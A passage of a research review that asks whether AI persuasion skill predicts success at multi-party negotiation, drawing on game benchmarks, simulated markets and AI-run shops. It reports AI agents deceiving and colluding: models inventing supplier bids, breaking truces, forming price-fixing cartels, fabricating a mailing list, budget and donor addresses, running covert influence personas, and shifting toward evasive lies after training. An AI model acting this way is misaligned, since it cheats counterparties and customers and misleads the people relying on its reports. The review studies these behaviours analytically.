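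The fair measure of learning is the 8-point gap between the two versions of TACTIC, though the comparison is based on only three runs. The full version improved by 15 points, but the version that could not learn from earlier games also improved by almost 7, so chance or easier later games probably account for some of the full version's gain.

All the language-model agents in *TradeWar* also used GPT-4o-mini, which missed almost half the possible deals in TERMS-Bench and got less of the surplus than the simple rule. The *TradeWar* results are therefore good evidence that reasoning and memory were not enough for a weak model. A much stronger model might recognize that an exporter was overcommitted before a delivery failed.

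### Whether more parties and more rounds make it harder

Researchers have tested language models in multi-party negotiation since 2023, when Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the benchmark LLM-Deliberation. One party proposes a deal, the others support it or make counter-proposals for a fixed number of rounds, and the first party then chooses a final deal. Each party has a private minimum score and will refuse any deal that falls below it.

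Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) obtained results close to the original and found that performance depended on both model size and the structure of the instructions. Carrasco Pollo and Kapetangeorgis (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, agreed that the benchmark is complex but found its comparisons between models ambiguous. In a newer version of the game, from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same agents play several games in a row and vote on each proposal, so trust built in one game can affect the next.

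Performance tends to be worse with more parties. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in markets with more buyers or sellers. Removing the component that modelled the other parties hurt performance more in the larger markets, while removing the one that interpreted images hurt it more with two parties. This is some evidence that groups demand more social modelling, though the two sets of scenarios could also differ in other ways.

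Another comparison shows a larger gap but is much less reliable. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) report that two agents following a structured bargaining procedure always reached a deal, while three agents dividing items among themselves reached one 4.2% of the time. The two groups had different tasks, and Albayaydh and Zhao describe the three-party results as unusable.

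Adding parties usually makes a negotiation harder, even for someone who proposes deals at random. Suppose each party would accept half of all possible packages, independently of the others. Two parties would agree on 25% of packages, but six would agree on only about 1.6%. To make the six-party game as easy as the two-party one, each party would have to accept about 79% of packages. Without an adjustment like this, a lower score with six parties could simply reflect the smaller number of acceptable deals.

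Extra parties can also make a negotiator's task easier, as the second buyer did for the council. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of three-person bargaining, notes that each participant's actions change the others' options. Whether a third person helps or hurts the negotiator therefore depends on who that person is and what she wants.

More rounds do not necessarily make negotiation harder either. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) varied the number of bargaining turns in 100 simulated disputes. Extra turns slightly increased the rate of settlement but made little difference to the parties' satisfaction or the risk of going to court. This is a fairly clean test of having more time to talk, but it is weak evidence about longer plans, in which an early mistake limits what the planner can do later.

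Zhang and colleagues came closer to that with a version of TERMS-Bench that links deals together. The agent carries its cash from one deal to the next and pays running costs for every period and every round of talks. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 took almost equal shares of the surplus in single deals. In the linked version, GPT-5.5 never went bankrupt and was one of five agents that finished with between $380 and $443 on average. Grok 4.20 finished with $110 and went bankrupt in one of its four sessions. Small weaknesses can evidently add up, but one bankruptcy is weak evidence, and the linked version added running costs as well as more deals.

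None of these studies changes the number of parties while keeping everything else equally difficult. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a simulated freight market. Every shipper negotiates a price separately with every carrier, and each side then ranks its deals. A matching procedure uses these rankings to decide who works with whom. The rules for each conversation stay the same while the number of shippers or carriers changes.

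One carrier was a program that had learned to negotiate only in isolated two-party talks. With nine shippers and nine carriers, it was among the best. With only seven shippers, its chance of getting a job fell from 62% to 16%. Seven shippers can still employ seven of the nine carriers, or 78%, so the shortage of work explains only a small part of the fall. A similar program that had practised against rivals found work more than 91% of the time in every condition.

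The program was not a language model, so a general model that had learned from single conversations might do better. The study also tested nine language models, but the largest had 72 billion parameters, far from the frontier. They lost to the market's two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none.

The first program probably collapsed because shippers prefer the cheapest carrier. A high price is a success in a single negotiation, but it makes the carrier a poor choice when the shipper can compare it with eight others. Similarly, a resident who drove a hard bargain with each councillor could find that the councillors would all rather deal with the supporters of the library roof.

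## Agents dealing with many people over longer periods

In the freight market, each carrier still negotiated with one shipper at a time. Social deduction games put everyone in the same conversation, so a message that reassures one player can make another suspicious. A hidden minority has to mislead the majority for several rounds, while the other players compare the minority's words with its actions.

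### Werewolf and Among Us

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves who know each other, and the rest are villagers. Each night, the werewolves choose a villager to eliminate. Each day, the survivors discuss who the werewolves might be and vote someone out. The villagers win if they vote out every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena so that AI models could play games like this against each other. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf on 22 January 2026. The models could, for example, notice that a player's votes contradicted their public claims and use this to win over teammates. But each model gets a single rating for both roles, so the rating doesn't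 show whether it is better at misleading others or at detecting players who do.

Wizwand's *Social Deduction Game Gameplay on Werewolf*, a table of results from October 2025, lists six agents built on Gemini 2.5. They won 67% to 84% of their games as werewolves but only 18% to 29% as villagers, so they seem to have been much better at misleading others than at detecting deception.

Much of this gap probably comes from the rules. The overall win rates in the table fit a game with five villagers and two werewolves. After the first night, four villagers and two werewolves remain, and if the players then vote out a villager, the werewolves win the following night. With random votes, the players would have a one-in-three chance of removing a werewolf on the first day and a one-in-four chance of removing the other on the second, so the villagers would win one game in twelve, or about 8%. Special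 roles, such as a villager who can check other players' identities, would raise this figure. Even so, the agents were probably better than chance at detecting werewolves, although they usually lost as villagers.

Comparing models that play the same role is fairer. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a benchmark that rates seven models separately as werewolves and as villagers. These ratings could reveal that some models are good at misleading others but poor at detecting deception, while other models show the reverse. However, each pair played only ten matches, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

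Agents can also compete with people. In Wizwand's *Social Deduction Game Play on Werewolf against human players (test)*, the best agent won 44% of the time, humans 40% and the weakest agent 21%. The best agent's lead over humans is small enough that playing as a werewolf slightly more often could explain it.

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) studied a similar game, Among Us. Crewmates try to complete tasks while one or more impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The researchers ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all copies of the language model Llama 3.2.

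Impostors won more often than crews. The number and length of discussions only weakly predicted the winner. Crews that ejected more players were more likely to win, partly because the rules let a crew win by ejecting every impostor.

About 91% of the deceptive statements were vague or evasive, such as a player's claim to have been near a room but not to have really seen what happened. Only 2% were outright lies. No type of deception reliably predicted victory. This is some evidence that using misleading language is different from getting a group to make the wrong decision, but it comes from one fairly weak model playing against itself. Milkowski and Weninger also cite earlier work on Among Us in which reasoning models were often very good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception.

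### Rivals in simulated markets

A simulated market can run for much longer than a game of Werewolf, and it lets agents make deals as well as talk. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how well AI agents run businesses, has built a benchmark like this called Vending-Bench. According to TechFeed, the second version gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine business. The model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and answers customers, and a single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

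Claude Opus 5 set a record in July 2026, with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model also invented supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. The council officer used the same trick when he invented a second buyer for the workbench.

In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay each other. They know that their rivals are AI but not which models they are. In one round in July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Rivals need little persuasion to accept a minimum price, because all of them earn more if everyone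 sticks to it. It is harder to judge who will stick to it and for how long. GPT-5.6 Sol's $400 lead in one round is weak evidence that breaking the agreement was profitable.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, so it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan is closer to heresthetic than persuasion because it would work by removing the competitor's alternatives. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested formed cartels in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, although the auctions lasted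 only eight rounds.

Running a business for a simulated year also tests memory. A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. When the window fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary, which loses detail. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 did worse when it was set to reason as much as possible. At that setting, it used about five times as much text for reasoning and needed more than twice as many summaries. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget things sooner, which could explain the worse result.

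The simulated markets are good evidence that recent models can plan around several rivals with aims of their own. But the rivals were also AI models, and a price-fixing coalition is unusually easy to build because every seller gains from it. The park campaign would leave some people worse off, because its money has to come from the library roof.

### Trading real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a more realistic test, a market in which AI agents traded people's actual belongings. Claude first interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to buy and sell. For the next week, each employee's agent advertised items, found partners and haggled without human intervention. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

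Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which it randomly assigned each person an agent, either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus made about two more deals per person than Haiku. The average price was about $20, and for the same item Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. These results fit the view that general ability carries over to social tasks.

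Interviews collected the owners' preferences in advance, so the agents didn't have to, but the interviews missed things. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents also didn't need a long plan, because a failed deal over a bicycle did not prevent a later one over a lamp. Project Deal is better evidence that agents can handle many separate negotiations than that they can build a coalition.

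### Shops run by AI

Running a shop is harder, because a discount today affects what customers expect tomorrow. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. It had to persuade employees to buy things at prices that made the shop a profit. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, often because customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also failed to take advantage of a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, a sale that required no further persuasion.

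Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop improved in its second phase and that weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic switched the agent to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added software that tracked customers and showed what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering requests.

An AI "CEO" that supervised the shopkeeper was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The CEO ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses. A copy of the same model is a poor check on mistakes that both are likely to make.

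The agents were still easy to fool. During a vote on the CEO's name, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". The shopkeeper agent accepted this and eventually announced that another employee had been elected as the actual CEO, and the project's overseers had to step in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters who took over the testing manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

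Other AI-run shops had problems similar to those of Anthropic's. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, with six different models and more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Reminding an agent to make a profit often corrected its behaviour, so it could apparently recognise a bad deal but did not keep the goal in mind when a customer asked for one.

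### Managing employees

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses that are open to the public and have human staff. For Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, it signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to $100,000. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna got the shop ready to open but failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

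Luna also had trouble with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months, it gave the employee warnings and extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which humans reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

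By September, Luna had about $60,000 left. The human clerk told IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot quotes, that it was almost as if he ran the shop himself and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

Luna did get people to cooperate. In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the shop opened, Luna described a new book club and agreements with local artists to sell their work. *When an AI agent opens a new store* quotes the other co-founder, Axel Backlund, as saying that Luna could do all the basic tasks individually but might lack something "more strategic". That is plausible, but the founders had not expected the shop to make much money, and there is no similar shop with a human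 manager to compare it with.

A café in Stockholm run by an agent on Google's Gemini had similar problems. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent did arrange electricity and internet, advertise for staff and obtain a permit for outdoor seating. Fortune (2026) adds that it interviewed barista applicants by phone and made offers without human help.

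The agent did worse at the daily work. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs attributed these mistakes to the agent forgetting earlier orders once they fell outside its context window. Within about a month, the agent had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales, though some of the spending was for setup.

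### Asking strangers for help

Campaigners often have to ask for help from people who, unlike shop customers or employees, get little in return. In 2025, agents in the AI Village, a project that gives several AI agents their own computers and a shared chat room, took on two tasks of this kind.

The first was to raise money for charity. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that four agents worked for about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,984. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most useful work, setting up a donation page, posting on Twitter and sending out a press release. But the agents spent much of their time writing documents and progress reports, until the organisers urged them to do something else. Sonnet also wrote donors a thank-you email, a sensible way to encourage further donations, but it didn't have their addresses and made one up.

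The second task, which the agents chose themselves, was to write a story and get 100 people to celebrate it in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to a park in San Francisco. Three agents had sent a total of eight emails to venues in 26 days. One agent, o3, invented a budget for the event. Another began negotiating with a venue before discovering that it cost $7,500, which the agents didn't have. The organisers eventually told the agents to pick a park. o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people, and all four agents spent four days looking for it, even though humans repeatedly told them it had never existed.

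If each email had an independent 10% chance of finding a free venue, eight emails would have a 57% chance of finding at least one, and 40 would have a 99% chance. To do as well with eight, the agents would have needed a 41% chance per email, and writing emails that persuasive would have been much harder than sending more.

When the agents did ask people directly, they often got what they wanted. One agent emailed two people who had signed up for the event to ask if they would host it, and both agreed. Another posted the same request on Twitter and found the volunteer who eventually hosted. But these people were already interested in the project, so they were much easier to persuade than a hostile councillor.

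A larger team does not necessarily raise more money. In 2026, 12 agents began raising money for Doctors Without Borders. AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!* reported five donors, and the agent gemini-3-1-pro, in *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, later put the total at $320 from 12 donors. That post also corrected the agents' belief that the previous year's total was $232, which had led them to set their target far too low. The new campaign had a stricter rule as well. According to gemini-3-1-pro, in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, the organisers had banned unsolicited outreach to humans, so the lower total is weak evidence that the newer agents were worse at fundraising.

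### Influence campaigns

Covert influence campaigns use many accounts to pursue political aims, though they aren't designed as fair tests of AI skill. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned an operator that used Claude to run more than 100 false personas on Twitter and Facebook for paying clients. Claude wrote posts in the personas' voices and decided when each persona should comment on, like or share real users' posts.

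Deciding when many accounts should act is closer to strategic social planning than writing one persuasive post is. The campaign's accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of its content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator was aiming for long-term engagement rather than viral posts. Interactions do not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so the campaign's effect on opinion is unknown.

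An earlier OpenAI report, from May 2024, described five covert campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. The campaigns used OpenAI's models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. OpenAI rated their impact on a scale from 1 to 6, and none scored above 2. It found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences.

Both reports involve models that are now old, and they cover only campaigns that the companies caught, while a better planner might be harder to catch. Those campaigns seem to have struggled mainly to get real people's attention, even though running many accounts is supposed to extend their reach.

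### Which failures were failures to persuade

The table sorts the main failures by their most likely cause.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Would better persuasion have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight venue emails in 26 days | Follow-through | Somewhat |
| Four-day search for an invented mailing list | Memory | No |
| No staff on opening day | Timing | No |
| Months of lateness without action | Memory and follow-through | Probably not |
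| Late bread orders | Memory and timing | No |
| Return of the discount codes | Follow-through and judgment of people | No |
| False claim about the vote for a CEO's name | Judgment of people | No |
| Duplicate snowboard | Elicitation | No |
| Small audiences for covert accounts | Access | Somewhat |

Few of these were failures to persuade, but the table probably understates how often persuasion failed. A customer who walks past a shop or a supplier who ignores an email leaves little evidence of why. Luna's post mentions suppliers who stopped replying, and better emails might have kept some of them. Reports of these projects also tend to include strange mistakes, such as the 3,000 rubber gloves, rather than ordinary ones, such as an unconvincing sales pitch.

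Some failures are also easier to fix than others. Better records and mandatory checks helped Anthropic's shop a lot, and similar tools could remind an agent to order bread or enforce its own attendance policy. Poor judgment of people lasted longer. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which makes an agent try to satisfy a customer's request even when it is a trick.

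Newer models may be less gullible. The shopkeepers ran on models from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.6, while the models that invented bids and formed cartels in the simulated markets were more advanced. But a model willing to deceive a supplier may still be bad at noticing when a customer is deceiving it. The simulated markets reward both deceiving others and detecting deception, so a high final balance does not show which improved.

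## Whether skill at one social task predicts skill at another

A forecaster who has only a persuasion score needs evidence that connects it to success with a group. Researchers can look for a connection between two tasks in three ways:

- correlation: give many models both tasks and see whether the same models do well on each
- ablation: remove a component from a system and see how much worse it does
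- training: train a model on one task and see whether it gets better at the other.

A correlation shows how well one score predicts the other, but not why. An ablation shows how much one system relies on one component. For example, copies of Cicero that sent each other random messages did about as well as those that wrote their own. Training gives the best evidence about causes because researchers can compare the same model before and after. o3 succeeded with people but failed with the rational bot. Uneven results like these show that a model can have one ability without the other, but not how often this happens.

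Ablation is hard to apply to a general model, which has no separate part for persuasion to remove. The result can also depend on what else the system contains. *MINDGAMES* (2026), a report on a competition between AI agents, describes a team that gave its agent a memory of what other players had said. The agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%, then rose to 45% when the team also trained the model on games played by a stronger model. The memory would have seemed harmful if the team had tested it only before training. No version had the training without the memory, so the results don't show that the memory helped either.

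### How correlations mislead

Suppose each new generation of models is better at both persuasion and planning because companies work on everything at once, and the two skills have nothing else in common. Each score is then the sum of a shared trend and a part specific to that skill. If the trend has a variance of 4 (variance measures how spread out the values are) and each specific part has a variance of 1, each score has a total variance of 5. The trend accounts for 4 of that 5, so the correlation between the two scores is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models released on the same day, the correlation is zero because the trend is the same for all of them.

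The 0.8 would still help someone predict whether the models of 2028 will plan better than today's, provided that companies keep improving both skills, but it would not help a resident choose between two models released this month.

Removing the trend over time can also hide a real connection between the skills. If models get better at both tasks because one general ability is growing, that ability rises with release date, so subtracting the effect of the date would also subtract the effect of the ability. A correlation that vanishes after the adjustment is therefore weak evidence that the skills are separate.

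Noisy tests cause the opposite error, making the correlation look weaker than it is. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between models rather than luck. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.3, or 0.49. Doubling the length of both tests would raise the reliabilities to about 0.67 and 0.75, and the observed correlation to about 0.64.

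The two errors can produce almost the same correlation. With the same pair of noisy tests, the correlation of 0.8 that came entirely from the trend would show up as 0.44. A measured correlation between 0.44 and 0.49 could therefore come from two nearly identical skills or from two that share only a trend over time.

### The general factor in AI benchmarks

AI models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on most others. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying factors that would explain this pattern, and with AI models it usually finds one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that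 the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. The two results are not fully independent, because both use data from the company Artificial Analysis.

The general factor partly reflects when models were released. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for this change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes two earlier analyses in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in Kearns's own data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. This is still substantial, so models probably differ in something general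 that neither date nor size explains.

The benchmarks hardly test persuasion or planning with groups, so they give little evidence about whether this general ability extends to either. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and paid professional work. The closest to a social test are two from the τ-Bench family, in which a model handles customer-service requests. One of them, τ²-Bench, was separate from the other benchmarks when Zhu grouped them by similarity. This might be because dealing with people is different, but there are many other possible reasons.

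Zhu also tried to predict each of the four benchmarks of professional work from a model's scores on the other eleven. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. A general score therefore predicts results on a new test well when that test resembles the old ones. A single index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, cannot show how well this holds for less similar tests, because it combines benchmarks on the assumption that they measure one thing.

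### Scores from games with other players

In the Diplomacy software built by Duffy and colleagues, models' scores when playing as France had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people see two models' replies and vote for the one they prefer. A chatbot rating is closer to a persuasion score than a maths benchmark is, because it depends on what one person thinks of a reply. However, people can like an answer without changing their minds.

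The correlation is also imprecise. With about a dozen models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Larger models did better at Diplomacy and also tend to get better ratings, so size could explain much of the correlation. The correlation is some evidence that general ability helps at Diplomacy, but it doesn't show that the most persuasive models are the best players.

Comparing different social games avoids the problem of benchmarks with no other people in them. MindGames Arena, the competition that *MINDGAMES* describes, is unrelated to the MindGames persuasion task. In 2025, 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 matches of four games:

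- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops between battlefields
- a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players talk and then choose whether to cooperate with each opponent
- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words it refers to
- Secret Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf.

The published rankings allow a rough check of whether agents that do well at one game also do well at another. These are the final ratings of the five small-model agents that qualified in the first three games.

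| Team | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 36.8 | 39.3 | 26.6 |
| STARS | 31.8 | 25.1 | 23.5 |
| RLGaming | 29.8 | 19.3 | 28.2 |
| Corleone | 17.4 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| Odyssean | 5.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 |

The agents' ranking in Blotto correlates at 0.7 with their ranking in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at −0.1 with their ranking in Codenames. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames rankings correlate at 0.1. With only five agents, a correlation of 0.7 or higher would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The Codenames ratings are also so close together that the ranking could easily be wrong, which would weaken any correlation with the other games.

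RLGaming's agent had the highest rating in Codenames, where it won 58% of its games, but it won only 1.9% of its 257 games of Prisoner's Dilemma. The team reports that its trained agents tended to end up never cooperating. Evidently, an agent that can predict how a teammate will interpret a clue can still be very bad at managing trust between rivals.

Some of the ratings measure whether an agent can follow the rules. Odyssean's agent lost 77 of its 79 games of Blotto by making invalid moves, so its rating reflects almost nothing about its strategy. Rule-following can also make ratings correlate across games that share no social skill, because an agent that formats its moves badly may lose at all of them.

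The problem was worst in Secret Mafia, where half of the final-stage games contained at least one error. RLGaming's entry, the top-ranked small agent, made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, while one lower-ranked agent made them in 111 of 132. But other players made errors in 129 of the RLGaming agent's games, and 61 of its games ended because of an opponent's error. If the agent won all 61, it won only about half of the rest, compared with 73% overall. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game, so there was little time to deceive anyone. *MINDGAMES* reasonably treats the Secret Mafia ranking mainly as a measure of surviving other agents' mistakes.

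### New situations and unfamiliar partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tested whether agents' social skills still work with strangers. Teams developed agents in public scenarios, and the organisers then put the agents into new scenarios with partners they had never met. In one environment, workers had to decide whether to strike. In another, the elders of two villages had to negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers happy.

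The agents scored 0.426 on average, where 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best. Only five of the 25 teams' agents clearly beat a standard "rational agent" supplied for comparison. Several participants said their agents had done much better in the public scenarios, which suggests that the agents' skill depended on familiar details. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model that was small even for its time, so the contest compares ways of building an agent rather than different models, and it is weak evidence about what current frontier models can do.

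Smith and colleagues also found that persuasion was the main ability separating the top agents from the rational agent. This may not show that persuasion and success with groups go together, because they did not test persuasion separately. They labelled each environment with the abilities it seemed to require, then estimated each agent's abilities from the situations in which it did well. They gave the persuasion label to four of the five environments, all except a haggling game. An agent could therefore look persuasive because it was good at something else those four had in common, such as keeping track of what a group had agreed.

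### Training on one task and testing on another

Training studies avoid many of these problems. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a small model on six two-party tasks and tested every copy on all six. The table shows four of the tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The two parties haggle over a price in Craigslist and Marketplace, negotiate five issues in the job offer task, and try to agree on a meeting time in the calendar task.

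| Trained on | Craigslist | Marketplace | Job offer | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Craigslist | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Marketplace | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Job offer | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Calendar | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Skill carried over well between the two price tasks. Training on Craigslist improved performance on Marketplace almost half as much as training on Marketplace did. But the copy trained on Marketplace became worse at negotiating a job offer, and the copy trained on scheduling became worse at both Craigslist and the job offer. This fits the PieArena results, in which the best models at haggling over a price were not the best at negotiating several issues at once. If training on one kind of negotiation can make a model worse at another, training it to sell insurance may not help it build a coalition.

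The order of training matters too. When Hua and colleagues trained one model on all six tasks in turn, its average score was 0.627 with an order chosen to maximize transfer and 0.562 with an order chosen to minimize it. How much a model gains from persuasion training may therefore depend on what its developer trains it to do next.

Hua and colleagues also trained a model to write down what the other side probably wanted, make its move and then predict the response. This training carried over to other tasks better than training on the moves alone. Models that predicted the next move accurately tended to get better deals, but models that inferred preferences well did not. A resident's assistant may therefore benefit more from practice predicting how a councillor will react to an offer than from practice describing what she wants.

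All six tasks have only two parties. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to group planning by training small models on three social deduction games, including Werewolf, with four to six players each. Each model first imitated winning play by stronger models, then was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on whether its team won.

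The reinforcement learning raised the main model's win rate from 57% to 81% on the games it practised, and from 40% to 54% on three similar games it had never played. The second gain is less certain. The 54% is somewhat optimistic because He and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on the new games. A repeat of the training reached 51% and then fell to 38%, while ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 46%. With a third more training, the main model's win rate rose to 86% on the practised games but fell to 45% on the new ones.

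The results differ greatly between the hidden team and the majority. This table shows the main model's win rate before and after reinforcement learning, with all six games combined.

| Role | Opponent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Same as in training | 44% | 61% |
| Majority | New | 41% | 57% |
| Hidden team | Same as in training | 52% | 74% |
| Hidden team | New | 38% | 38% |

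When it played on the majority side, the model learned to vote with its teammates more often and, in Werewolf, to share what it had secretly found out about other players. These habits worked about as well against a new opponent, but what it learned about misleading people worked only against the opponent it had practised with. A model that learned to persuade one simulated councillor might similarly have learned her particular weaknesses, so developers who want the skill to transfer would probably need to vary the people it practises persuading.

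On a ranking based on 17 games, the trained models improved at games with hidden roles, and two of the three model sizes improved at bargaining. The models did not improve significantly at other kinds of game, such as bluffing games.

One effect of the games did carry over to ordinary conversation. In a test where an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news, outright lies fell from 47% of dialogues before reinforcement learning to 31% after the longest training. Partial lies, such as evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. In the games, the model had similarly learned to make fewer false claims that others could check and more accusations that were impossible to check. Practice with a group can therefore change how a model treats one person, but He and colleagues did not measure whether the evasive answers were more convincing.

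In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) trained models on one dialogue game and tested them on others. Training on games about space and vision, such as exploring a map, transferred best, and for some games, training on a different game helped more than training on the game itself. Part of what transfers between social tasks may therefore be general skills, such as keeping track of a changing situation, rather than an understanding of people.

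### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies measured one-shot persuasion of people and multi-person planning in the same set of models, and there may be no published comparison of this kind. Duffy and colleagues came closest by testing persuasion inside Diplomacy, but they used only three models and an AI target. None of the training studies trained a model to persuade one person and then tested it with a group, which is the direction of transfer that matters most to a forecaster.

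If the true correlation is 0.9 and noise reduces it to 0.49, a correlation study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To exclude the time trend, researchers would have to choose models released within a few months of each other, and there may not be 30 such models that differ much in ability.

A training study would be easier. Researchers could have the same model try to win a simulated budget vote, with people playing the councillors, both with and without the method Hackenburg and colleagues used to pick its most persuasive replies. They would also need to record how many councillors came to like the park, because if the method didn't change individual minds there, the study couldn't fairly test whether changing minds wins the vote.

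## How a forecast should divide social capability

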